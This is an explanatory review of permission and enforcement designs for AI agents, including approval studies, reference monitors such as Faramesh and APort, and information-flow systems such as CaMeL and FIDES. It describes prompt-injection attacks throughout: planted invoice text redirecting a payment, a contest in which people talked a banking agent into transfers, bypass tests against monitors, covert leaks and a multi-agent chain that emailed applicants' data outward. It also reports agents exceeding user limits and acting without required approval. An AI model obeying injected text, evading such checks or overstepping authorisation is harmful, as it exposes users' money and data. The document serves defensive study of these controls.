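Twelve of the systems try to limit users' effort, usually by letting them write rules in ordinary language or by predicting the rules from the request. Eleven define their policies using formal methods, so each rule has a precise meaning that software can analyse. Twelve use deterministic enforcement, which means no AI model decides whether an action complies.

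None of the 21 systems fully achieves all three aims. Of the low-effort systems, five also enforce their rules deterministically and two also have formal policies, but none does both. Sharma and Grossman's AC4A, which can limit an agent to one day of a calendar, comes close but does not define its resource types formally. Prudentia has formal policies and deterministic enforcement but relies on frequent prompts.

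Michael and Roesner think a single system could combine all three, because existing systems already combine pairs of them. The aims still conflict somewhat, because if a model turns a user's ordinary words into a precise rule, the software may perfectly enforce a wrong interpretation.

Their definition of deterministic enforcement is also broad enough to include asking the user to decide whether an action complies. No model judges the action in that case, but the experiments on approval suggest that a tired user's decision is hard to predict.

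In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. These products tended towards two extremes. At one extreme, users had a lot of control but had to answer frequent prompts. ChatGPT's chat mode, for example, asked for approval of every action covered by a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to approve these actions in advance.

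At the other extreme, users did little work but had little control and could not easily see how the product made its decisions. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It could open Gmail there without the approval that chat mode required.

The same product could switch between asking for approval and acting without it, and not tell the user. With Claude's permission set to "Needs approval", the researchers saw it create an email draft without asking. A technical log marked the request as not requiring approval. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not turn off this automatic review and keep using the tool. Codex also had an automatic reviewer, but it was off by default, and users could switch it on or off for a whole session.

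The commercial products did better than the research systems in one respect, letting users change or revoke a permission later. Only six of the 21 research proposals clearly allowed this. But in Claude Cowork, the researchers could not revoke a folder permission from an existing session within the app.

Since that review, Anthropic has made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, effective 14 August. On 22 October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week.

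### Rules that users write in advance

A user could avoid both constant prompts and an opaque reviewer by writing a few standing rules, such as "never delete anything". Yan tested this in August with 113 people who did not work in the software industry (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026).

Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, with no attacker involved. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, went beyond those tasks.

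One group of participants approved or denied every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

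| Result | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

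The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved every action. It was 14.5 points lower than with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups still completed necessary actions at a high rate. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time compared with approving every action.

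The rules blocked so little because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which brought the decision back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

Broad categories may explain part of this. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. But both actions in the private-information category were overreaching, so "never" would have blocked only overreaching actions there. Still, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" for that category, without knowing in advance which actions the rule would cover.

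The higher approval rate does not prove that writing rules makes people more permissive, because participants in the rules group saw a prompt only for categories they had marked "ask", while those in the other groups saw all seven overreaching actions. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the rules group, to bring its size closer to that of the others. The gaps in blocking were larger in the initial randomised sample, though only 16 people in that sample were in the rules group.

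Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counts an action as overreach if it goes beyond the assigned task, but a principal can extend the task. All 31 participants in the rules group who were asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight agreed to it, and many people would welcome the call. Someone who knowingly buys the $12 travel insurance has authorised the purchase, even if the assistant should not have assumed they wanted it.

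Other approvals are harder to explain this way. Before the simulated day began, participants answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group later got a prompt about something they had said the assistant should never do, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or been less careful because no real money or data was at stake. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much overreach they had blocked.

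### Asking more often or less often

The main reason for an agent to ask its principal more often is that the principal can supply limits that appear nowhere else. AuthorizationBench, in which simulated users answer an agent's questions, provides some support for this. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before completing the task, and in 21.6% of the runs in which they did not.

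This association may not be causal, because the agents chose when to ask. An agent that asks may also be more cautious in other ways, and some tasks may make the limits easier to notice, which could prompt both a question and restraint. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, but those adjustments cannot rule out every such difference.

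The timing of the questions also complicates the comparison. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked the user something, every question came after the first overstep, too late to prevent it. A fairer test would randomly assign some agents to ask before acting and compare the results.

The simulated user also never approved a forbidden action, whereas Yan's participants approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, depending on the group. Zhang and colleagues say studies with real people are needed before anyone concludes that asking caused the lower rate.

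Anthropic argues for asking people for approval less often because its automated reviewer is more reliable than a person clicking through prompts. In the test where people refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, the reviewer blocked 89%. Anthropic sells the product, but the gap is too large to dismiss. However, the commands in the test were clearly dangerous, so the result may not apply to actions such as a payment to a new account, which looks much like any other payment. Anthropic also recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

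Fewer prompts do not guarantee more careful answers. In Yan's experiment, the automated reviewer asked participants about 10 actions instead of 18, including every overreaching one, yet they blocked slightly fewer of the overreaching actions than the group that reviewed everything. The session took about 11 minutes, so it provides little evidence about fatigue over a working day.

Asking the user for approval less often works only if something else stops the unauthorized actions that nobody reviews. An automated reviewer can block an action that seems to exceed the user's request, but it cannot grant permission on the user's behalf. It can only estimate what the user has already allowed. Fixed limits don't require estimating intent, but they cannot cover a decision that nobody foresaw.

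The evidence favours sending a few prompts, with more information in each, to someone who can act on it. For the $4,800 payment, a useful prompt would show the amount and the full account number, and state that the account number came from the invoice and differs from the one the firm last used. The manager could then call the supplier on a phone number already on file before answering.

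## How are fixed limits enforced before an action runs?

A manager can closely review only a few payments a day. The rest depend on limits that software applies automatically, such as the invoice agent's $5,000 ceiling, its $20,000 daily total and its list of approved suppliers. The software needs an enforcement point that every payment must pass through, and computer security has had a design for one since 1972.

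### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The main worry was that a malicious user with a legitimate account would write a program to take control of the machine. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported an expert panel's answer, the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do.

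The panel set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking.

- **It must be tamper-proof.** A check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- **It must run every time.** If some programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
- **It must be small enough to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise, nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases or that it always runs.

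Anderson applies these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with that restriction switched off. If the operating system is counted as part of the monitor, then the monitor contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

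The panel also put little trust in such break-in exercises as proof of security. The exercises can reveal flaws, but a team's failure to break in doesn't justify calling the system secure.

In an agent, the untrusted program is the model, along with any text that steers it, so the monitor belongs between the model's tool call and the tool. Faramesh, a control layer that Fatmi proposed in January 2026, checks each request once the model can no longer influence it and before it changes anything outside the agent. The model can propose any action, but only those the monitor permits can run.

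### Reducing a request to one form

A model can generate requests for the same action in many forms. In one of Fatmi's examples, an instruction to deploy a firm's payments software to its live systems may arrive as an English sentence, as a "deploy" call with the environment "prod", or as a "release" call with the environment "production". A rule that checks for the word "production" would miss the second version.

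Faramesh therefore converts each request to a canonical form, a single standard description of the action, before checking it.

1. Software extracts the parts of the request that affect what will happen and drops everything else.
2. It fills in default values, replaces synonyms with terms from a fixed vocabulary and puts the fields in a fixed order. The result describes who is acting, on which system, with what operation, resource and parameters, and how far the effects could spread.
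3. It computes a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the canonical form changes.

For the invoice agent, "$4,800", "4800.00 USD" and "USD 4,800" would all become the same amount. In one of Fatmi's tests, all 10,000 inputs that should have matched produced the same hash.

The conversion relies on someone having correctly listed which terms mean the same thing. If the list doesn't link two names for the same supplier, a ban on the first name leaves the second usable. If it merges two suppliers with similar names, permission to pay one also covers the other.

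English sentences are harder to convert than structured calls because they have to be interpreted. Faramesh's test workload includes only structured variations, such as reordered fields, alternative names and omitted defaults. Faramesh's worked example has three versions of an email request that differ in field order, a trailing space and an empty field.

Designers also disagree about what the standard form should contain. *AIRGuard* (2026) adds the action's expected effect and the item that most directly led the agent to propose it. For the redirected payment, that item would be the invoice. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) sets a separate requirement for each field, so permission to use text in a message does not also authorise the choice of recipient.

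### Permit, defer or deny

Once Faramesh has the canonical action, it applies a decision function:

B(A, P, S) → permit, defer or deny

A is the canonical action, P is the policy and S is the relevant system state, such as how much the agent has paid out that day. The $5,000 ceiling depends only on A, while the daily total also depends on S. The decision does not use a model, so identical inputs always give the same result.

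"Defer" suspends the action until something changes, usually because a person has to answer a question. In Fatmi's design, the answer becomes part of S and the function runs again, so the answer does not release the action directly. Suppose the firm's policy defers payments to new accounts and the manager approves one an hour later. If other payments have used up the daily total by then, the second evaluation refuses the payment.

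Faramesh also blocks an action when it cannot reach a decision, for instance because the policy is missing or the check times out. Engineers call this failing closed. In 200 trials with timeouts or an emergency stop, it denied or deferred every action. However, a fault in the checker also stops legitimate work, which would delay the firm's payments to its suppliers.

Limits that depend on state can also fail because of timing. Suppose the invoice agent has paid out $11,000 and two copies of it each propose a $4,800 payment at the same moment. Each payment is within the daily limit when checked against $11,000, but together they bring the total to $20,600, which exceeds it. Fatmi accepts that a boundary like Faramesh cannot rule out every such race without locking the shared state while each action completes.

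In *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a monitor deducts each action from its allowance before the tool runs. The paper's proofs assume that the monitor handles one call at a time. A failed attempt still uses up the allowance, because the monitor may be unable to determine whether the action took effect. An agent with permission to send one report could therefore lose its only chance to send it because of a fault in the mail server.

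### The signed permit

A verdict protects the firm only if it controls whether the tool runs. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out that an "allow" verdict does not by itself show that the action depended on it, because the tool might have run anyway.

When Faramesh permits an action, it issues a signed artifact that contains the action's hash. The tool has to reject any request without a matching artifact. If some component changes a payment's account number after the check, the hash no longer matches and the payment fails. The proof of possession in RFC 9449 would not detect that change.

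An artifact can have an expiry time, after which the boundary has to evaluate the action again. An operator can also revoke the artifact before anyone uses it, and it can be limited to one use. Fatmi submitted the same request a million times through 64 parallel workers, and it never ran twice.

That would stop a network fault from causing the invoice agent to pay twice, but it only catches exact duplicates. If the model proposes the second payment with an amount one cent higher, the hash is different and the payment counts as a new action. If a firm owes a supplier $500 every month, the second month's payment could also be mistaken for a duplicate of the first unless the canonical form includes the invoice number.

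An ordinary bank will not ask for a Faramesh artifact, but the firm can get a similar result by withholding the bank credential from the agent and releasing it only after a permit, for that one action. Fatmi suggests this for tools in general.

Fatmi also argues that existing identity systems would need to add a boundary like Faramesh's, because they check who may use a resource and not whether a particular action should run. That goes too far, since *From Intent to Execution Grant* notes that some existing systems can already evaluate the exact parameters of a request, and that developers could build the remaining parts from established policy languages, capabilities and monitors. Firms often lack a tool that will not run without a decision on the particular action.

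### Faramesh's timings and bypass tests

Faramesh took a median of 2.24 milliseconds to reach a decision, and 95% of decisions took no more than 9.61 milliseconds. Those times include converting the request, evaluating 256 policies and storing a record of the decision. At the median speed, a turn with 300 tool calls would take about two-thirds of a second longer. The developer ran these tests with program-generated requests on a single Apple M1 workstation with a local log. A service shared by many agents over a network would probably be slower.

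Fatmi also tried to get around the boundary in several ways.

| Attempt | Successes |
|---|---|
| Call the tool directly, without going through the boundary | 0 of 10,000 |
| Reach the tool through different client software | 0 of 10,000 |
| Reuse a valid artifact for a different action | 0 of 10,000 |
| Use an artifact issued under an outdated policy | 0 of 50,000 |

Fatmi configured the tool in these tests to require an artifact. The results are good evidence that such a tool rejects requests without one, but they don't cover tools that have no such requirement. They also have the limitation that Anderson's panel saw in failed break-ins.

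Another of Fatmi's measurements is harder to reconcile with these zeros. The paper defines coverage as

coverage = 1 − (executions without a valid artifact ÷ execution attempts)

Under normal operation, coverage was 0.9993. By this formula, about 7 in every 10,000 attempts ran without a valid artifact. With deliberate bypass attempts added, coverage fell to 0.9987, or 13 in 10,000.

Fatmi attributes the gap in normal operation to faults that the test software introduced on purpose and to deliberately malformed requests, but does not explain why these attempts count as executions. They should not have lowered the figure if the tool rejected them, and if the tool ran them, something got past the boundary. Fatmi does not say which happened, so the figure cannot support the paper's claim that the boundary is "non-bypassable by construction".

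The claim is also narrower than it sounds. Later in the paper, Fatmi states that nobody can bypass the boundary if and only if it sits on the path of every action with outside effects, and treats any path around it as a deployment mistake. This is close to true by definition, and the firm still has to find all the paths.

Other work gives more attention to Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to verify. Fatmi gives short proof sketches. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the core of their monitor in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program, and the monitor runs the same functions that the proofs describe. They still have to trust the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the core, and the developers' descriptions of what each tool does. The proofs don't rule out a tool that is described as reading a file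 but also sends it somewhere.

### Passports and policy packs

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) proposed a similar check two months after Faramesh. Each agent has a passport, a signed credential that lists what it may do and within what limits. The paper's sample passport allows an agent to fetch web pages, read files and make payments of up to $5,000 each.

A separate file called a policy pack contains the rules for one kind of action. The pack for refunds, slightly simplified, looks like this:

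```
required:  amount, currency, reason_code
deny if    amount > limits.max_per_tx
deny if    currency NOT IN limits.supported
deny if    reason_code NOT IN limits.codes
```

When the model proposes a tool call, the agent framework pauses it and runs the check. The software confirms that the passport is active and includes this kind of action, then finds the matching pack. If there is no matching pack, the software refuses the call. Otherwise, it checks that someone has verified the agent's identity to the level the pack requires, and then applies each rule. The rules can only compare numbers and look values up in lists, so the check always finishes, but it is hard to write a rule that combines, say, a manager's approval with a 30-day average.

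The first version of the format also judges each call separately. Uchibeke acknowledged that an agent could split a large transfer into small ones that each pass, and planned to add running totals in the next version. Faramesh avoids this problem by making the state an input to every decision. At the time of the March paper, the specification included an option to refer an action to a person, but the software did not.

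The median check took 53 milliseconds over 1,000 requests to an online service, not counting network travel time. Running the check locally took longer, 174 milliseconds, because it required starting a separate Python process. Neither figure is directly comparable with Faramesh's, since the two developers measured different set-ups.

Uchibeke founded APort, which develops the software and tested the design in a public contest with a $5,000 prize. Participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers. At the easiest level, where the policy allowed almost any payment, they succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). At the hardest level, all 879 attempts failed.

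The hardest level's policy allowed no payments at all, which makes the contrast less impressive. Blocking every payment stops theft, but so would not giving the agent a payment tool. Participants also chose which levels to attempt, so the two groups may have differed.

A better test followed in September, when *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models, with and without the check. Three of the five levels allowed payments to some recipients and not others, as the invoice agent's policy does. At those levels, the models sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. In 25,370 of the runs with the check, a payment to a permitted recipient still went through.

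Many runs reused attacks by the same participants, so they are not independent. Allowing for this, Uchibeke calculates that the true failure rate could be as high as 0.38% per participant session. The result also covers only one payment tool at a simulated bank, with a policy that its developers had set up correctly.

### Authorisation or alignment?

Uchibeke calls the mismatch between an agent's abilities and its proper limits "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem". Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Training changes how likely a model is to do something but cannot guarantee any single output, whereas a rule outside the model produces the same result however persuasive the attacker has been.

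This is right for actions that a rule forbids. The 140 forbidden transfers happened because the models complied, and the check would have stopped each one without anyone having to work out why.

But the same experiments show that training also prevents many unwanted transfers. Without any outside check, the 14 models sent money to a forbidden recipient in only about 0.2% of runs. In the original contest, the model declined to request a transfer in a quarter of the attempts at the easiest level, where no rule would have stopped it. Uchibeke's paper recommends using alignment, outside checks, sandboxes and later evaluation together, and warns that removing any one leaves a gap.

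The conclusion is most clearly wrong when the rules allow several actions but only one is right. An agent with permission to pay forty suppliers still has to choose whom to pay and how much. Many of the oversteps in AuthorizationBench were of this kind, because agents crossed limits that users had never stated. Whether an agent keeps to an unstated limit depends on the model.

### What the limits catch for the invoice agent

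Suppose the firm puts a boundary in front of its payment tool and adds a verified account number to each entry on its supplier list. The policy permits a payment only if the account is on the list, the amount is at most $5,000 and the day's total stays within $20,000.

| Proposed payment | Paid earlier that day | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $4,800 to the supplier's verified account | $10,000 | Permit |
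| The same payment | $16,000 | Deny: the total would reach $20,800 |
| $4,800 to the new account number in the invoice | $10,000 | Deny: the account is not on the list |
| $7,000 for a genuine invoice that the manager wants paid | $10,000 | Deny: over the ceiling |
| $4,800 to an approved supplier's verified account, for goods the firm never ordered | $10,000 | Permit |

The third payment is the redirected one that passed every check when the list contained only names. *Trident* (2026) describes an almost identical case in which an email gives an altered account number for a caterer. Its payment rule accepts an account number only if it comes from the firm's own vendor records, so it rejects the one from the email. Once the agent has looked up the caterer in those records, the rule allows one payment to the account on file and then expires. If no rule covers a proposed call, Trident asks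 the user instead of letting a model write a new rule on the spot, because a manipulated agent could then influence its own limits.

Both designs depend on accurate records. Shivakumar and colleagues note that a compromised directory can supply a wrong address even when the monitor follows its rule correctly. If someone changed the account number in the firm's supplier list to their own, the boundary would permit the next payment to go to them.

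The last payment in the table passes without any such tampering. A dishonest supplier invoices the firm for goods it never ordered and asks for payment to the supplier's usual account. The account, the amount and the total are all within bounds, so the function returns "permit" every time. The check in *APort Vault* has a similar limitation by design. Every payment in its tests followed a message from someone trying to extract money, and the check let thousands of them through because the recipients were on the list. Uchibeke does not count these as failures, but cautions that a permitted payment does not prove that the task was legitimate.

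A rule that requires a matching purchase order would catch the false invoice, but adding or changing rules has its own risks. Shivakumar and colleagues give an example in which an agent may delete item A once and item B once, and the software checks the permission for B first. Suppose someone widens that permission to cover either item. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, so a job that used to work fails. It can instead delete A a second time under the other permission, which nobody intended.

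Their software can warn when a policy change would break an existing job. Of the 51 changes the researchers wrote, it certified all 21 that kept every existing job working and none of the 30 that broke one. But a change can pass this check and still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on how many times an agent may send a report breaks no existing job, but it lets the agent send the report twice.

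Faramesh offers a more modest precaution, a shadow mode in which the boundary records its decisions without enforcing them. The firm could run the purchase-order rule this way for a month to see which genuine payments it would have blocked, though the rule would not stop any payments during that time.

### Other routes to the same payment

Even a perfect policy on the payment tool does not affect a payment made some other way. Suppose the invoice agent also has an email account and a browser signed in to the bank's website. It could enter the payment in the browser or email a clerk to request it. According to *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026), the boundary is closed for an action only if every available path to an equivalent effect is either subject to the same check or blocked. The firm can sign the browser out of the bank, but it cannot easily take away email, which the agent needs for questions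 to suppliers, so it would have to rely on the clerk to refuse.

The condition is much harder to meet for an agent that can run commands on a computer. Anderson's panel met the same difficulty in 1972. It thought a carefully built system could be secure on existing machines if users could only query a database, but not if they could write programs. An invoice agent with a few fixed tools is like the database users, while a programming agent is like the users who write programs. When a programming agent runs a script, the tool call may reveal almost nothing about what the script will do.

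Some designers have therefore moved the monitor below the tool layer. *Kairos* (2026) notes that a monitor at the tool layer detects only the actions an agent declares. Its own monitor sits where an isolated environment exchanges data with the outside world, so it covers scripts as well as tool calls. *Tether* (2026) monitors system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. It infers simple actions from these calls, such as reading, copying or uploading a file, and checks those actions against the policy.

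Moving the monitor improves its coverage but can leave it with less information about what an action means. For example, it may detect a file leaving the computer but be unable to tell whether the file is the summary the manager asked for. *Kairos* acknowledges that authorisation often depends on where data came from, which its monitor can only approximate, and on intentions that nobody can specify in advance. A monitor that must immediately allow or block an action will therefore block some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

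*Kairos* therefore lets the monitor hold an effect and decide on it later, while the agent carries on working. If the monitor blocks the effect, it has to notify the agent. Otherwise, the invoice agent might email a supplier to confirm a payment that was never sent.

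## How can limits depend on what the agent has already read?

Suppose the invoice agent may open any supplier's contract and email any supplier with a question. If it opens one supplier's contract and then emails the prices to a competing supplier, it leaks confidential data through two permitted actions. A limit that applies to each action separately can prevent this only by banning the agent from reading contracts or from sending email, and the agent needs to do both.

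The safety of changing a supplier's account number also depends on what the agent has already read. No invoice can have prompted the change if the agent hasn't opened any, but if the agent makes the change after reading the $4,800 invoice, the new number may belong to a thief.

### Labels that follow the data

Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1970s as information flow control. Software attaches labels to data, computes labels for anything derived from that data, and checks the labels before an action runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label for agents. In the simplest version, a confidentiality label marks data as public or secret, and an integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted.

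When an agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. The symbol ⊔ stands for this combination:

public ⊔ secret = secret

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

A label can also be a set of people. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of the two. For integrity, the sets instead list who could have written each document, so all four people could have influenced the summary.

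Two rules then cover many of the harms. A consequential action, such as a payment, may run only if trusted data produced it. A message may go out only if every recipient may read the data in it. The second rule would stop the agent from emailing contract prices to a competitor. The first applies to the redirected payment:

| Step | Data | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| The manager types an instruction | "Pay the invoices due this week" | Trusted |
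| The harness opens the invoice | The full text | Untrusted: an outsider wrote it |
| A model extracts the account number | The new number | Untrusted: it came from the invoice |
| The model proposes a payment | The call, with the new number in it | Untrusted: trusted ⊔ untrusted |

The payment tool requires a trusted account number, so the software refuses the call. The number would be labeled "untrusted" even if the supplier had really changed banks, because the label means only that an outsider could have chosen the number.

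Language models make this kind of tracking harder. Anything in the prompt may affect a tool call, so the cautious approach is to give the model's output the strictest labels in the prompt. Under this rule, once an ordinary agent has read one invoice, everything it proposes is untrusted, and it can no longer make payments. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, address this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

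### CaMeL fixes the plan first

In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a gap that Google DeepMind researchers later found in this arrangement. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Planted text in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the privileged model will then send the document there.

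CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2025, closes this gap by also tracking where each value came from. For the invoice agent, it would work as follows.

1. The privileged model turns the manager's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of Python, before it has access to any invoice.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
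3. When the program needs a fact from an invoice, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a fixed format, such as an amount or an account number.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that inspects the arguments and their tags and then allows or refuses the call.

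The program might look like this:

```
for invoice in get_invoices():
    details = ask_quarantined_model(
        "Find the supplier, amount, due date and account", invoice)
    if due_this_week(details.due_date):
        send_payment(details.supplier, details.amount, details.account)
```

An instruction hidden in an invoice cannot add a line to this program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the invoice was opened. The hidden text can still change the value of `details.account`. But that value is tagged as coming from the invoice, so a policy that accepts only trusted accounts will refuse the payment.

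Willison likes the design partly because it does not rely on another AI model to detect attacks. If a detector catches 99% of attacks, attackers can still search for the 1% it misses.

The fixed program also limits what the agent can do. If a manager asks it to complete the jobs on a to-do list, the privileged model cannot write the steps because it is not allowed to read the list. Debenedetti and colleagues also acknowledge the burden of writing and maintaining the policies, and they do not regard prompt injection as fully solved.

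### FIDES lets the agent look

FIDES, a design by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses its steps one at a time. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the data's label with the label of the conversation so far. If the data would make the conversation less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, for example to forward three emails to a colleague. A policy can require that the recipient's address be trusted while still allowing an untrusted message.

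If the model needs to know what a variable contains, it can open the variable, which makes the whole conversation untrusted and rules out some later actions. Or it can ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer. For example, if a user wants to know whether any email requests a meeting, the answer can be limited to "true" or "false". An attacker might cause the wrong answer but cannot fit an instruction into it, so a policy could let the agent act on that answer while still treating longer text as untrusted.

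Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, without these restricted answers, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace messaging. Without policy checks, attackers' instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary GPT-4o agent and 21 times against FIDES. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged.

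The security therefore came from the policy checks, and FIDES's main contribution was to let the agent complete more tasks despite them. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
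| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel because the policies allowed most travel tools to run on untrusted data anyway, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models are old, so these figures probably understate what the design can do today.

Costa and colleagues regard some of the failures as intended, and a better model would not help with those. In many banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the policy then blocks the payment. The invoice agent's whole job is much like these tasks.

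Microsoft has since added FIDES to its toolkit for building agents as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) lists several weaknesses. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats data from that tool as trusted and public, which removes the protection without warning. Once untrusted text enters the conversation, the rest of the run normally stays untrusted, even if the later steps have nothing to do with that text.

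### How much harmless work the checks block

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports an independent test of CaMeL with two models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With policy checks on, no attack succeeded in any finished run, but CaMeL completed only 37.5% of the tasks when there was no attack. With the checks off, it completed 67% to 71%, and five attacks succeeded in 622 finished runs.

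With the fixed plan but no policies, five attacks succeeded in 622 runs, which is few but still more than a bank could accept. The plan provides much of the protection by itself because, in about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or a file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on the full benchmark. An adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. In both tests, the researchers were promoting their own designs, and CaMeL might have performed better if it had been tuned for these tasks.

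Policies cause only some of the failures. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL and their own extension of it on the same 97 tasks without attacks. Both systems blocked 17 tasks. In another 22, both allowed a plan that did not do what the user wanted. The researchers expect a stronger planning model to reduce that number.

CaMeLoT checks the plan before any tool runs, so the agent doesn't spend half an hour on a job that a policy will block at the last step. It can also enforce the order of events, such as requiring approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. A similar rule could require the invoice agent to do a purchase-order check before every payment. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the model an example of the violation so that it can write a new plan. But some facts, such as who has access to a shared file, are available only while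 the plan is running, so CaMeL's later checks are still necessary.

When an action is blocked, the software can ask a person to approve it, so the task need not fail. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that most published comparisons are therefore unfair, because they compare a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected one that, in practice, would need someone to approve its consequential actions. A fairer measure is how many approvals each agent needs to complete the same work. On AgentDojo, even basic labels cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

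The agent Prudentia builds on FIDES but tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action that depends on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once instead of answering ten prompts. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without human help.

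Vouching for data saves the user effort but is riskier than approving a single action. A user who skims an emailed list of jobs and misses one that an attacker planted has vouched for that job too.

### Leaks that labels miss

An agent can reveal a secret without copying it anywhere. Suppose a planted instruction leads the agent to email a stranger the word "rich" if the customer's bank balance is above some threshold. The message contains no part of the balance, but the stranger learns something about the balance by receiving it.

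CaMeL stops a program from sending an email if the decision to send it depends on secret data. Garby and colleagues found a subtler leak that it misses. A program sets a public flag to "rich" at the start and clears it only if the secret balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that clears the flag never runs, so CaMeL never labels the flag as secret. The program can then send an email that depends on the flag. The researchers also found that an attacker could use CaMeL's automatic retries to extract a secret one bit at a time, by observing whether the policy blocked each attempt.

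FIDES deliberately does not try to prevent this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing it would mean banning almost every publicly visible action after the agent reads anything secret, which would make the agent much less useful.

An attacker can also use untrusted data to influence which steps of a fixed plan run, but cannot add new ones. In the invoice program, a false due date can make an invoice count as due this week. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the two-model design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, calls this "branch steering".

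Labels can disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The database contained a planted instruction. The first two agents treated it as untrusted data, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

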